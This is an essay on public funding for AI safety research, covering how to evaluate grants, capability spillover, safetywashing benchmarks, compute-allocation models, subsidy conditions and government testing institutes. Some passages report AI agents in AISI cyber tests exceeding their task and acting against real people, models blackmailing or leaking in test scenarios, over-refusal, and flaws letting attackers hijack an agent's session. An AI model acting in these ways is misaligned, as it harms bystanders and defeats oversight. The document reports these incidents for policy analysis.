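The £360 million in expressions of interest doesn't show that there were enough good projects to justify that sum. An expression of interest takes much less work than a full proposal, and some applicants will have adapted one they had written for another funder. The number of institutions also doesn't show how many applicants were new to AI safety, because an institution is counted whether its applicant is an economist who had never thought about alignment or a safety researcher applying widely for funding.

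The 60 grants don't settle the question either. Most of the projects probably began around the end of 2025 or the start of 2026, so at the default length of one year they would only now be finishing, and many will run longer. AISI asks each grantee for a final report and checks whether the project delivered what it promised. These checks are a reasonable way to look after public money, but they don't show whether the grantee would have done the same work without the grant. Counting the papers that thank the fund for its support doesn't show this either.

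The fund may also struggle to keep the people it attracted. The February 2026 announcement promised a second round in the summer. By August, according to the project's website, applications were closed and AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI may have good reasons, such as wanting to learn from the first round, but a young researcher who spent the spring preparing a second-round application has lost time and will be more careful about building a career on this funding.

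### Comparing winners with near misses

AISI could find out how much difference its grants make by following the people it turned down. For a typical grant of size G, let p₁ be the share of winners who carry out their project, and p₀ the share of similar applicants who carry out theirs without the grant. Then each grant leads to p₁ − p₀ additional projects, and

cost of one additional project = G / (p₁ − p₀).

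Suppose 90% of applicants who win a £450,000 grant carry out their projects. If 50% of unsuccessful applicants carry out theirs some other way, each grant adds an average of 0.4 projects, so each additional project costs about £1.1 million. That cost rises to £4.5 million if 80% of unsuccessful applicants go ahead anyway, and falls to about £560,000 if only 10% do. The value of the fund therefore differs by a factor of eight between the highest and lowest of these rates, even if the quality of the research is the same.

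AISI should compare winners and unsuccessful applicants who were close to the funding line, because the comparison only works if the two groups are similar. It could take the 20 lowest-scoring winners and the 20 shortlisted applicants who came closest to winning, and see what both groups are working on after one, three and five years.

Forty people, 20 in each group, are too few to detect anything but a large effect. If 60% of the winners and 40% of the near misses were still working on safety after three years, the difference would be 20 percentage points, but the margin of error would be about 30 points either way. With 200 people in each group, the margin would be about 10 points. To reach that sample size, AISI would have to combine several rounds or join with other funders who ask their applicants the same questions.

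Two features of the Alignment Project make it harder to compare winners with near misses. There may be no single cutoff for funding, because each funder could use its own criteria. The near misses also received four weeks of expert help, which may have been enough to get some of them started. The comparison would therefore show only what the money added beyond that help, and would understate the effect of the whole programme. AISI could separately measure the effect of being shortlisted by following applicants who narrowly missed the shortlist.

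A lottery would be simpler. Reviewers would fund the clearly excellent proposals, reject the clearly weak ones, and draw lots among those they can't separate. The British Academy has awarded small research grants this way since 2022. If later differences between the lottery's winners and losers are larger than chance would produce, they come from the grant. A lottery might also be fairer, since reviewers can't tell the 60th best proposal from the 61st.

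The researchers' publications would show whether they stayed in the field, and experts who don't know who received a grant could judge the quality of the work. AISI should also record where people came from, because a grant that moves a researcher from medical AI to alignment adds to safety research at some loss to medicine. If a charity funds an applicant AISI narrowly rejected, it has less money for others, so some of the benefit of an AISI grant may go to a project that never applied to AISI.

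None of this would be expensive. Paying all 800 applicants £200 each to answer a survey would cost £160,000, about 0.6% of the fund. Somebody would need to be responsible for organising the work before the first grants go out, because unsuccessful applicants are hard to persuade to cooperate years later. Brookings (2023) published a proposal that the NIH appoint a chief economist to run such experiments on its own grants. AISI could give the same task to one of its research staff.

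Even a perfect comparison of applicants would leave out people who never applied but started thinking about alignment because a government was offering money for it. AISI could estimate this effect by sending its researchers to explain the open problems at randomly chosen university departments, then comparing how many people publish on AI safety over the next few years in the departments it visited and those it didn't.

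## Whether safety research also speeds up AI capability

A grant that brings a good researcher into AI safety can backfire if the research helps companies build more powerful systems sooner. The standard example is training models on human feedback. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach an AI system a goal that nobody could write as a formula. People compared pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one in each, and the system learned to do what they preferred. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot could do a backflip. Part of the motive was safety, since a system that pursues a badly written goal can do harm even when it works as programmed.

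OpenAI then used the method on language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The smaller model also made up facts less often and could produce text that was less abusive. These were real safety benefits, but the same training turned a program that continued text into an assistant that followed instructions. In November 2022 OpenAI released an assistant of this kind, ChatGPT, and its success drew far more money into AI development.

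Whether this was a good trade depends partly on how soon somebody else would have found the method. Every company with a language model wanted it to follow instructions, so the safety researchers may have brought ChatGPT forward by only a year or two, though that is a long time in AI.

### When spillover defeats the purpose of a grant

Capability spillover, the part of a safety result that also makes AI systems more capable, does much of its harm by leaving less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that if companies develop AI twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the models at each level of capability, so they make less progress on safety before the next level arrives.

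A safety research grant raises risk if the preparation time that other safety researchers lose because of it matters more than the discoveries it funds. Suppose that other researchers lower the risk from a future dangerous model by 3% for each month they have to prepare, and that a grant pays for a method that lowers the risk by a further 10%. If the method also brings the model forward by three months, the risk still falls slightly, but at four months the risk rises.

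Nobody can estimate precisely how much a safety project speeds up AI capability, but some projects clearly carry less of this risk than others. A test that shows whether a model can help make a biological weapon does little to help a developer build a more capable model. A method that lets an AI agent work for a week without supervision may be safer than the alternatives, but it also lets companies sell agents for jobs that agents couldn't do before.

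Some spillover is useful because companies adopt safety methods that improve their products. They began training models on human feedback without a law requiring it. They might not have adopted a method that made models equally safe but slower and less helpful.

But the commercial value that leads companies to adopt a safety method also gives them a reason to fund the research themselves. Public funding for safety projects that greatly improve AI capability is therefore likely to add less research than funding for other safety projects, and the research it adds speeds up AI more. A government needs a special reason to fund such a project. For example, companies might want the product improvement but neglect the part that makes it safe. Publishing the results also helps developers in rival countries, which matters to governments that believe they are in a race.

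### How many safety tests measure general ability

A funder that wants to pay for safety research needs a way to distinguish it from general AI progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether the models that score well on safety tests are simply the most capable ones. They used principal component analysis to combine the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. This method finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' test scores.

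They then ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. The table gives some of their results, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

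| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising superhuman AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
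| GCG | It resists automatically generated attack strings | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

On about half of the tests studied, scores correlated closely with general capability. MT-Bench is the test most similar to the human feedback example. People prefer answers from a more capable model, so a company can raise its model's score by making the model more capable.

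These correlations show that more capable models tend to do better on some safety tests, but they don't directly measure whether safety research makes models more capable. Teaching a model to avoid common misconceptions, for example, may not improve its mathematics at all.

The results are still useful to a public funder because they suggest which problems will shrink without its help. A grant for reducing misconceptions may add little if bigger models repeat fewer of them anyway. Problems with negative correlations, such as flattery and knowledge of weapons, are likely to get worse, so research on those is a better use of public money.

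Grants are also easier to misuse when scores on a safety benchmark correlate strongly with general capability. A team that promises better scores on TruthfulQA can deliver them by switching to a larger model. Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one source of safetywashing, because researchers have a reason to present capability work as safety work if that appeals to the funder.

Sometimes a funder can avoid this by choosing a different measure of the same thing. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, also improves when the model gets more questions right, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.96 in the language models that Ren and colleagues tested. The correlation was 0.20 for a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy. Comparing two safety methods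 on the same model also removes the effect of size, although Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often abandon such rules once a test becomes popular.

### What researchers have found since

Later studies have found similar problems in newer models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more closely with scores on capability tests than with scores on other tests with the same label. The pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

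The earlier warning had little effect on how developers report BBQ, a test of social bias. Ren and colleagues had found that one part of it mostly measured capability, and they criticised developers for reporting it as a safety result. In the newer study, accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

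Tests of refusal are an exception to the link with capability, but models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. If a funder judged a project only by how many harmful requests its model refused, the researchers could succeed by making it refuse nearly everything. Desai and colleagues also found that tests marked by another AI model tended to agree with one another whatever they were supposed to measure, so a team's choice of marking method could affect its apparent success.

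The same question arises with AI agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four tests of agent safety on up to 22 models. In one, a model reads a record of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Models with more general knowledge were better at this overall (a correlation of 0.71), but hardly better at recognising harmless records (0.16). Whether the test measures capability therefore depends on how one scores it.

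More knowledgeable models did worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour. This supports the view that some safety problems won't disappear as models improve, though 21 models are too few to be sure of the size of the effect. A small sample had already misled Wang and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.85 for harmless records when they had tested only nine models, but later found 0.16.

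### Funding protection before danger

Differential technology development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2002, is a broader way to decide what to fund. Its supporters want governments to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for research funding and regulation in their working paper, *Differential technology development*. Their example is clean energy, where governments pushed low-emission technology ahead of its competitors because it could replace something more harmful.

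Protective technology can work in several ways. A method for detecting deception makes AI models less dangerous. A tool that repairs hospital software protects people against someone else's model. A system that can only design drugs might replace a general model that could also design poisons. The principle applies to all three because it concerns when each technology arrives relative to the danger.

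A funder could judge a proposal for automatic software repair as follows:

1. Estimate when the danger will arrive. Suppose criminals will have cheap AI tools for breaking into hospitals in 24 months.
2. Estimate when the protection would arrive without a grant. If that is in 36 months, hospitals will be exposed for a year.
3. Estimate how much sooner the grant would deliver it. If it would take 28 months instead, the exposed period falls to four months.
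4. Allow for spillover. If the research also helps criminals get their tools three months earlier, hospitals are exposed for seven months, which is still five fewer than without the grant. If it helps them by eight months, the grant achieves nothing.
5. Ask who else would pay. If a software company was about to do the same work, the funder should spend its money elsewhere.

The dates would be guesses, but writing them down would force the funder to explain why it expected the protection to come first. It would also show which guess mattered most. In this example, a funder that was unsure about the spillover could give the repair tool to hospitals before publishing how it works.

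In the UK's Alignment Project, Bei Jiang's work on estimating how often a model fails seems unlikely to make models much more capable. Another of its projects, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's work on the training process, is harder to judge, because more predictable training could make models safer but could also be cheaper. This uncertainty isn't a reason to reject the project, but the fund could ask the team to test each new method's effect on both safety and general capability, using the same starting model, and to discuss the results before publication if the capability gain is large.

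*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes a 1955 article in which John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, argued that the parts of technology are too intertwined to suppress only the harmful ones. Attempts to keep military science separate from open science worked for "perhaps half a decade" at most. This is a strong objection to trying to prevent a technology forever, but a five-year delay would still be very valuable if the goal is only to develop protections before the harmful technology arrives.

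A defence may also fail to cover every danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction that AI might help people build. The threat of retaliation won't deter terrorists who are willing to die, so each weapon needs a defence that stops it. Better vaccines, for example, wouldn't protect the power grid from an attack. The paper accepts that defences could prevent some disasters, which justifies funding the most promising ones but not doing without other safeguards.

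### Where the computing power for safety comes from

The computing power that safety research uses can also affect how fast AI advances. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026), Gan models a single AI company and assumes that it initially devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Anthropic estimated, using rough labels for the work, that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026.

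The model covers the same 18 months as Gan's model of racing companies. During this time the company may lose control of its AI. The danger in any month is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the risk from having a model at the current capability for one month, k is the risk from each increase in capability, and S is the company's accumulated safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the risk in every later month. If H is the total risk added up over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

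Extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, more powerful models arrive on the original dates, but people get less use of AI until then. If it comes from capability research, development slows down. Halving the capability research share, for example, delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. This gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but the company also spends longer with a dangerous model at each level.

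In Gan's main scenario, a percentage point of computing power moved to safety reduces the danger by 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. Taking it from customers is still better, because they would lose more from a delay in development. Gan assumes that once development ends, customers can use the computing power that capability research no longer needs, which would give them 95% of the total. If they could use less than 63.5%, it would be better to slow capability research as well.

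This conclusion is sensitive to how much of the computing power capability research has at the start. If it has more than 64%, slowing it is the better choice however much computing power customers could use later. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that any extra computing power for safety there should come from capability research. But that 73% also includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on research could be below 64%.

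When chips are scarce, a government that buys them for safety researchers leaves fewer for others. If AI companies then have fewer chips for capability research, the purchase slows AI progress slightly as well as supporting safety research. If hospitals and small businesses go without instead, the purchase doesn't slow AI progress, and it leaves them worse off.

### Why early spending protects more

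In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so a discovery in the first month protects people for the whole period and one in the last month for only a few weeks. Customers also lose less by giving up computing power early, because the models are weaker then and each unit of computing does less for them.

The next table compares ways to use what customers give up. In each case, they lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth, and capability research keeps its 50% share.

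| How much computing power goes to safety | Chance of catastrophe if 75% at the start | Chance if 25% at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout, with no loss to customers | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% | 14% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% | 14% |

The chance falls from 75% to 51%, and about 7 of those 24 percentage points come from spending early. Most of that improvement comes from switching just once between a high and a low share, so a funder wouldn't need a very precise timetable.

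These percentages are calculated from assumed risks and are not estimates of the real chance of catastrophe. The 75% is the same AI Futures Project figure that Gan used for racing companies. Gan also used the group's judgement to set how productive safety research is, taking it to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance from 75% to 40%. If such a pause lowered it only to 50%, the best schedule would leave the chance at 58% instead of 51%.

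The result depends heavily on the assumption that safety research works well. If safety research were a quarter as productive and the underlying danger stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would be 98% at the original shares, and raising the safety share to 14.5% would lower it only to 97%. The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. If the danger continued beyond that and only growing safety knowledge reduced it, the same increase in the safety share would leave the chance of catastrophe at about 99%.

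The comparison between early and late spending is more reliable than the percentages, but it doesn't always hold. Safety research might become much more productive as models improve, because researchers could study the dangerous behaviour directly or use AI to do the work. In that case, saving some of the money for later could be worthwhile. How fast safety research can progress is separate from how much computing power it gets.

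### What spillover changes in the model

Gan also considers cases where safety research speeds up capability, with each unit of computing power spent on safety advancing capability as much as a fifth of a unit spent on capability research. The effect on risk is surprisingly small. When 14.5% of computing power goes to safety, this spillover raises the chance of catastrophe from 58.1% to 58.7%.

The effect is small because capability research already has so much computing power. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.5% adds the equivalent of 1.9 percentage points to a capability effort of about 51%. Because returns also diminish, capability research runs only about 2% faster, and the final level arrives around six days early.

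Spillover matters more for how much computing power the company can devote to safety. It brings better models sooner, so customers lose less when computing power goes to safety. A regulator who knew this could raise the safety share within the same limit on customers' losses and bring the chance of catastrophe down to about 53%. Not knowing about the spillover therefore leaves the chance of catastrophe more than 5 percentage points higher, a far larger increase than the spillover itself causes. Uncertainty about how productive safety research is, by contrast, makes little difference to the best fixed shares in the cases Gan tests.

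Spillover could still be harmful. In Gan's model, it is small and steady, and depends on how much computing power safety researchers use. But human feedback was a single discovery that used little computing power and changed what companies could sell. Another such discovery could bring dangerous models forward by months, and it would spread to rivals, whose reactions the model leaves out. The figures therefore give some reassurance about funding a lot of ordinary safety research, but not about funding a project that might lead to another product like ChatGPT.

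### Cheaper computing for everyone

Governments also support computing power in general, which companies can use however they like. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled companies that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. In their model, the company with the best performance is most likely to win the market, but a disaster hurts all of them.

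For each company, performance p and safety s are

p = B × (computing for performance)^β

s = A × (computing for safety)^α × p^(−θ).

Safety is measured in odds, so s = 9 means a 9 in 10 chance that the company doesn't cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the company is at each kind of work, while α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra computing power. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance improves.

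Suppose α and β are both one half, and cheaper chips lead a company to use four times as much computing power for both safety and performance. The performance of its AI system doubles. If θ is 0.5, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 90% to 93%. If θ is 1, the chance stays at 90%, because the extra safety work exactly offsets the added risk from the more powerful system. If θ is 1.5, the chance falls to 86%.

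When the companies are alike, cheaper computing therefore lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. A tax on AI chips, which Jones mentioned as a way to pay for safety research, would have the opposite effect, improving safety only when a subsidy would reduce it.

Nobody has a good measurement of θ for frontier models, and it probably differs from one danger to another. More capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, which suggests that θ is low for that problem. They also contain more knowledge about weapons, so preventing misuse probably gets harder as they improve. A government worried mainly about weapons should be more cautious about making computing cheaper for frontier companies than one worried about false answers.

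### Which company gets the subsidy

A subsidy for one company also changes how hard its rivals compete. Jensen and colleagues consider two companies, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same computing power. In their example, a government can halve the price of computing for either company.

If safety gets much harder as performance improves, helping the stronger company is usually better than helping the weaker one. With a bigger lead, the stronger company can spend more on safety without fearing that it will lose. Helping the weaker company would narrow the gap and push both to cut corners on safety. But if θ is very high, the safest choice is to subsidise neither.

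If safety is easy to combine with performance, helping the weaker company can be better than helping the stronger one. Both companies are then willing to invest in safety, and a bigger lead for the stronger one would push the weaker one to take more risks to catch up. This holds when either company could cause a disaster. If only the winner could cause one, helping the stronger company is better in almost every case.

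In the model, a large enough subsidy to one company can make disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can put its cheap computing power into safety. A moderate subsidy to the same company may make disaster more likely by intensifying the race. The result also depends on companies caring only about winning. A company that wanted powerful AI for its own sake might spend the subsidy on developing it faster, and a government that created a monopoly would have to contend with that company's power.

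Subsidising the more careful of two competing companies isn't always the better choice for a government. If one company understands how difficult safety is and the other thinks it is trivial, subsidising the first is better, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. If their views differ only somewhat, the subsidy can reduce safety. And if the careful company is careful because it would lose more in a disaster, it can be better to subsidise its reckless rival. The subsidy reduces the pressure on the rival to cut corners, and the careful company won't cut many even when it falls behind.

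Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, but did not prove them in general. They also looked at prices for a whole company, so the results have little bearing on universities, which don't compete for the same prize. Giving a small start-up free time on a British supercomputer probably has little effect on the frontier race. The model is more relevant to a large subsidy for a company that could overtake the leaders.

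If a government lends companies computing power that they may use only for safety research, that condition is weak on its own, because a company can move its other chips to capability research. According to Gan, Anthropic has described its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". If a company already uses 1,000 chips for safety and the government lends it another 500, it can switch 500 of its own to capability research and still obey the rule. To prevent this, the contract would have to require at least 1,500 chips for safety in total and let someone check how the chips are used.

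## Whether public money changes what AI companies do

Governments can make funding conditional, for example through a contract that sets how many chips a company must use for safety, but a company that doesn't want the public chips can ignore it. Governments can also use research money to employ people who test the companies' models and report what they find. Funding conditions work because companies could lose the money, whereas these testers have to rely on persuasion, publicity or legal powers.

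### How a condition works

Suppose a government lends a start-up computing power on condition that the start-up tests its models for dangerous abilities before release. The start-up agrees because the computing power is worth more to it than the tests cost. Inspectors then check the test records, and the start-up loses the computing power if it has skipped a test.

The penalty has to make up for the cheating that inspectors miss. If skipping the tests saves a company £1 million and inspectors catch one offender in four, cheating is profitable on average unless each company caught loses more than £4 million.

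Funding conditions also have less influence on richer recipients. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.3 billion a week. If a required test delayed a launch and cost the company 5% of one week's revenue, it would lose $65 million. No ordinary research grant would persuade a company to accept that loss. A university laboratory that pays its staff out of one grant will accept much more demanding conditions.

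### The rules on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified bacterium could escape and spread disease, and in 1974 a group of prominent researchers called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. Two years later the NIH, the US medical research agency, issued safety rules. Although the NIH called them guidelines, following them is a condition of its funding for this research, according to the training slides *NIH Guidelines Overview*.

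NIH's rules on recombinant DNA research reach further than most grant conditions. If an institution takes any NIH money for such research, all its researchers in the field have to comply, including those whose own projects have other funders, because a dangerous organism can escape from a privately funded lab as easily as from a publicly funded one. Local biosafety committees review the work, according to an NIH brochure. If the rules are broken, the agency can suspend or end an award, or require its prior approval for every such project at the institution, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. Because these penalties can affect colleagues who did nothing wrong, researchers have a reason to watch one another.

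The NIH cut some of its funding to Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, after he put modified genes into two patients abroad in 1980 without the necessary approval.

Companies without NIH money did not have to follow the rules. Congress considered several bills in 1977 to extend them to industry but passed none. Many companies complied voluntarily, partly to avoid a law. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977 that applied the NIH's rules to everyone doing this research there, so a biotechnology company that opened a laboratory in the city had to obey rules that officials had written for grant recipients.

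The better evidence for the rules is that the NIH, as a funder, got a whole academic field to adopt safety reviews within a few years, without an act of Congress, and could change the details as knowledge improved. The lack of any known epidemic from this research is weaker evidence, because biologists came to think that most of the experiments were less dangerous than they had feared, and the NIH relaxed the rules from 1978 as their views changed.

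In 1976, most people who could do recombinant DNA experiments worked at institutions that depended on federal money, but most people who build frontier AI models today do not. Funding rules like the NIH's would therefore work well for university AI laboratories and hardly at all for OpenAI, unless lawmakers made them legally binding, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did with the NIH's rules.

### The Human Genome Project's ethics budget

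A government can also require its own programme to spend a share of its budget on studying the harm it might do. The best-known case is the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003. James Watson, who first led the project at the NIH, announced in 1988 that part of the budget would pay for research on the project's effects on society. People worried, for example, that insurers would refuse customers whose genes put them at risk of disease.

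*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces US funding for this research, which began with the Human Genome Project. The NIH's genome centre first set aside 3% of its budget for it and reached 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other main American funder, set aside 3% after Senator Al Gore criticised it for setting aside nothing. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum at the NIH centre. By the end of fiscal 1999 the two agencies had spent about $76 million on the research, and the NIH programme still receives more than $20 million a year.

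The programme had results outside universities. Dolan and colleagues credit it with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how American health insurers and employers can use genetic information. Its research also informed a report that was used as evidence in the case in which the Supreme Court ruled against patents on natural human DNA. The act and the ruling both bound companies that had never taken a genome grant. But Congress passed the act 13 years after the first bill, and many other people campaigned for it, so nobody can say how much the research contributed.

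The programme was less successful at staying independent. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes Watson as later saying of it, "It kept us from being attacked". In 1996 Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned book on behavioural genetics, and the head of the programme's working group, Lori Andrews, resigned in protest. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had to have limits. The other members resigned after an outside review recommended restructuring the group, and their replacements had a narrower advisory role.

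Dolan and colleagues conclude that agencies outside the NIH should make national policy on such questions. They also point out that before the programme there was almost no literature to base a policy on. They think it would be a mistake to demand that every such grant change the law.

A similar share of AI funding could be large. Five per cent of the $5 billion the White House has pledged to the Genesis Mission, its programme to speed up science with AI, would be $250 million, nearly twice what the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is likely to have in a year. Congress would have to define what counts as safety research, and the genome case suggests it should also let another agency choose the projects.

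### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University tried attaching a condition to grants for individual AI projects. Researchers who apply to its Institute for Human-Centered AI also write about the risks their work could create for society and how they would reduce them. A panel of reviewers from several disciplines reads this statement and can ask for changes. The institute releases the money only after the researchers have completed the review.

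In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, about which people the researchers planned to consult, about whether the data represented the people it was supposed to, and about dual use, meaning that someone could use the results to do harm. Of the researchers who answered a survey or gave an interview, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) reports that the review was still required after five years.

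These figures are encouraging, but researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to speak well of the process. Nobody measured whether the changed designs reduced harm. The review's main advantage is that it happens before a project starts, when a researcher can easily replace a dataset or drop a risky experiment. After two years of work, the same change might ruin the project.

Most funders ask a vaguer question. The NSF, for instance, judges proposals on their "broader impacts" as well as their scientific merit. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that such criteria give applicants little incentive to mention possible harm, because the wording is about benefits. An applicant who volunteers that a method could help hackers may lose to one who doesn't. Stanford reduces this problem by asking every applicant about risks.

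### Conditions on AI money today

Public money for AI research comes with many conditions, but few of them concern what a frontier company does with its own models. The table gives some examples, with American chip subsidies for comparison.

| Public support | What recipients accept | How far the condition reaches |
|---|---|---|
| NSF grants | Reviewers judge the project's effects on society as well as its science | The proposal |
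| European Union research grants | Applicants assess ethical issues, including those that AI raises | The funded project |
| UK Alignment Project | Grantees report on milestones, normally before each payment | The funded project |
| Computing from the US NAIRR pilot | Users must be based in the United States, and some donors limit the topics | The project that uses the computing |
| US life sciences grants | Synthetic DNA must come from suppliers that attest to screening | Purchases for funded research |
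| US subsidies for chip factories | No major expansion of advanced chipmaking in China for ten years | The whole company and its affiliates |

*Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* proposed that all funding calls for AI research include an assessment of whether the planned system would be trustworthy. That would make the conditions on academic funding more consistent, but it still wouldn't cover companies that don't apply for funding.

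The chip subsidies are the exception because they are so large. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, companies such as Intel, TSMC and Samsung could each get billions of dollars towards American factories if they accepted limits on their business in China. A company that breaks this condition may have to repay the whole grant. The condition also applies to the whole company, as the NIH's rules apply to a whole institution. If it had covered only the subsidised factory, a company could have used the grant to build in Arizona and its own money to expand in China.

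An AI equivalent would require any company that took public support to let state experts test all its frontier models. A British start-up that uses a public supercomputer might well accept. A frontier company would probably want grid access or government data in return, and one that already has enough electricity and data can still refuse.

### Paying for warnings

A government could reward companies for reporting danger instead of asking them to slow down. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. When a company warns that its model can break into common software, defenders can repair the software, but a rival may also conclude that the company is ahead and speed up its own research.

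In Ding's model, the company issues a warning if

k ≤ b − K × x.

Here k is the cost of preparing the warning, b is the company's total benefit from giving it, K is what the company loses if the rival speeds up, and x is the chance that the rival does so. The benefit b includes the lower risk of an accident and any government reward.

Over a range of cases, x rises in proportion to b. In those cases, doubling b doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. An official who counted the warnings and checked their accuracy would think the reward was working and would not notice that the race had become faster.

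In the model, warnings still reduce the risk of an accident if the company gives them only to prevent one, because it then warns only when the repairs would do more good than the rival's reaction would do harm. A government reward removes this safeguard, because the company may then give a harmful warning for the money. Ding finds that some reward can make people safer when the company itself has little to lose from an accident, but that the reward should be limited. A confidential reporting channel also makes a rival less likely to react to each public warning. A public institute could run such a channel if the companies trusted it and it could reach the people who have to make the repairs.

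### What the institutes' researchers do

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, give governments their own staff to test frontier models. They mainly test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, and how easily users can get past its safeguards. AISI also studies whether people could lose control of a model. Some of this work has to be done inside government. When it set up AISI, the UK government argued that tests bearing on national security depend on very sensitive knowledge that company staff or university researchers wouldn't normally have.

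According to the Centre for Future Generations, the British institute hired quickly by working like a start-up inside government, and within 81 days of its founding it had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier companies. The American institute took 74 days to hire Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety. The European Union's AI Office still had no chief scientist or head of AI safety after more than 104 days.

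The quality of the staff seems to affect access as well as results. Some companies told the think tank that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work. This is anecdotal, but it makes sense, since a company gains little from giving its model to testers who find nothing new.

Governments find it harder to keep AI testers than to hire them. AISI has advertised research posts at up to £145,000 a year, high for the civil service but low for a frontier company. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Such moves spread knowledge of how governments test models, but a tester who hopes for a job at a company may also hesitate to embarrass it. A waiting period before testers could join a company they had tested would reduce this conflict of interest, though it would also make testing jobs less attractive.

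AISI's tests also go out of date. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built, a practice network that a model tries to break into. Once the best models can beat a range, it no longer shows which of them is more dangerous, and the institute has to build a harder one.

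State testers can also cause harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as an attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing.

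Several other organisations had similar incidents, so the failure wasn't unique to government. AISI published what went wrong, which gave companies a chance to fix the same weakness in their own tests. It also lost weeks of its riskiest work during a busy period for new models.

### Findings that companies acted on

The clearest public evidence that the institutes change what companies do comes from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with both institutes. CAISI had tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and found two previously unknown security flaws. An outsider could have combined them with another kind of attack to take over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

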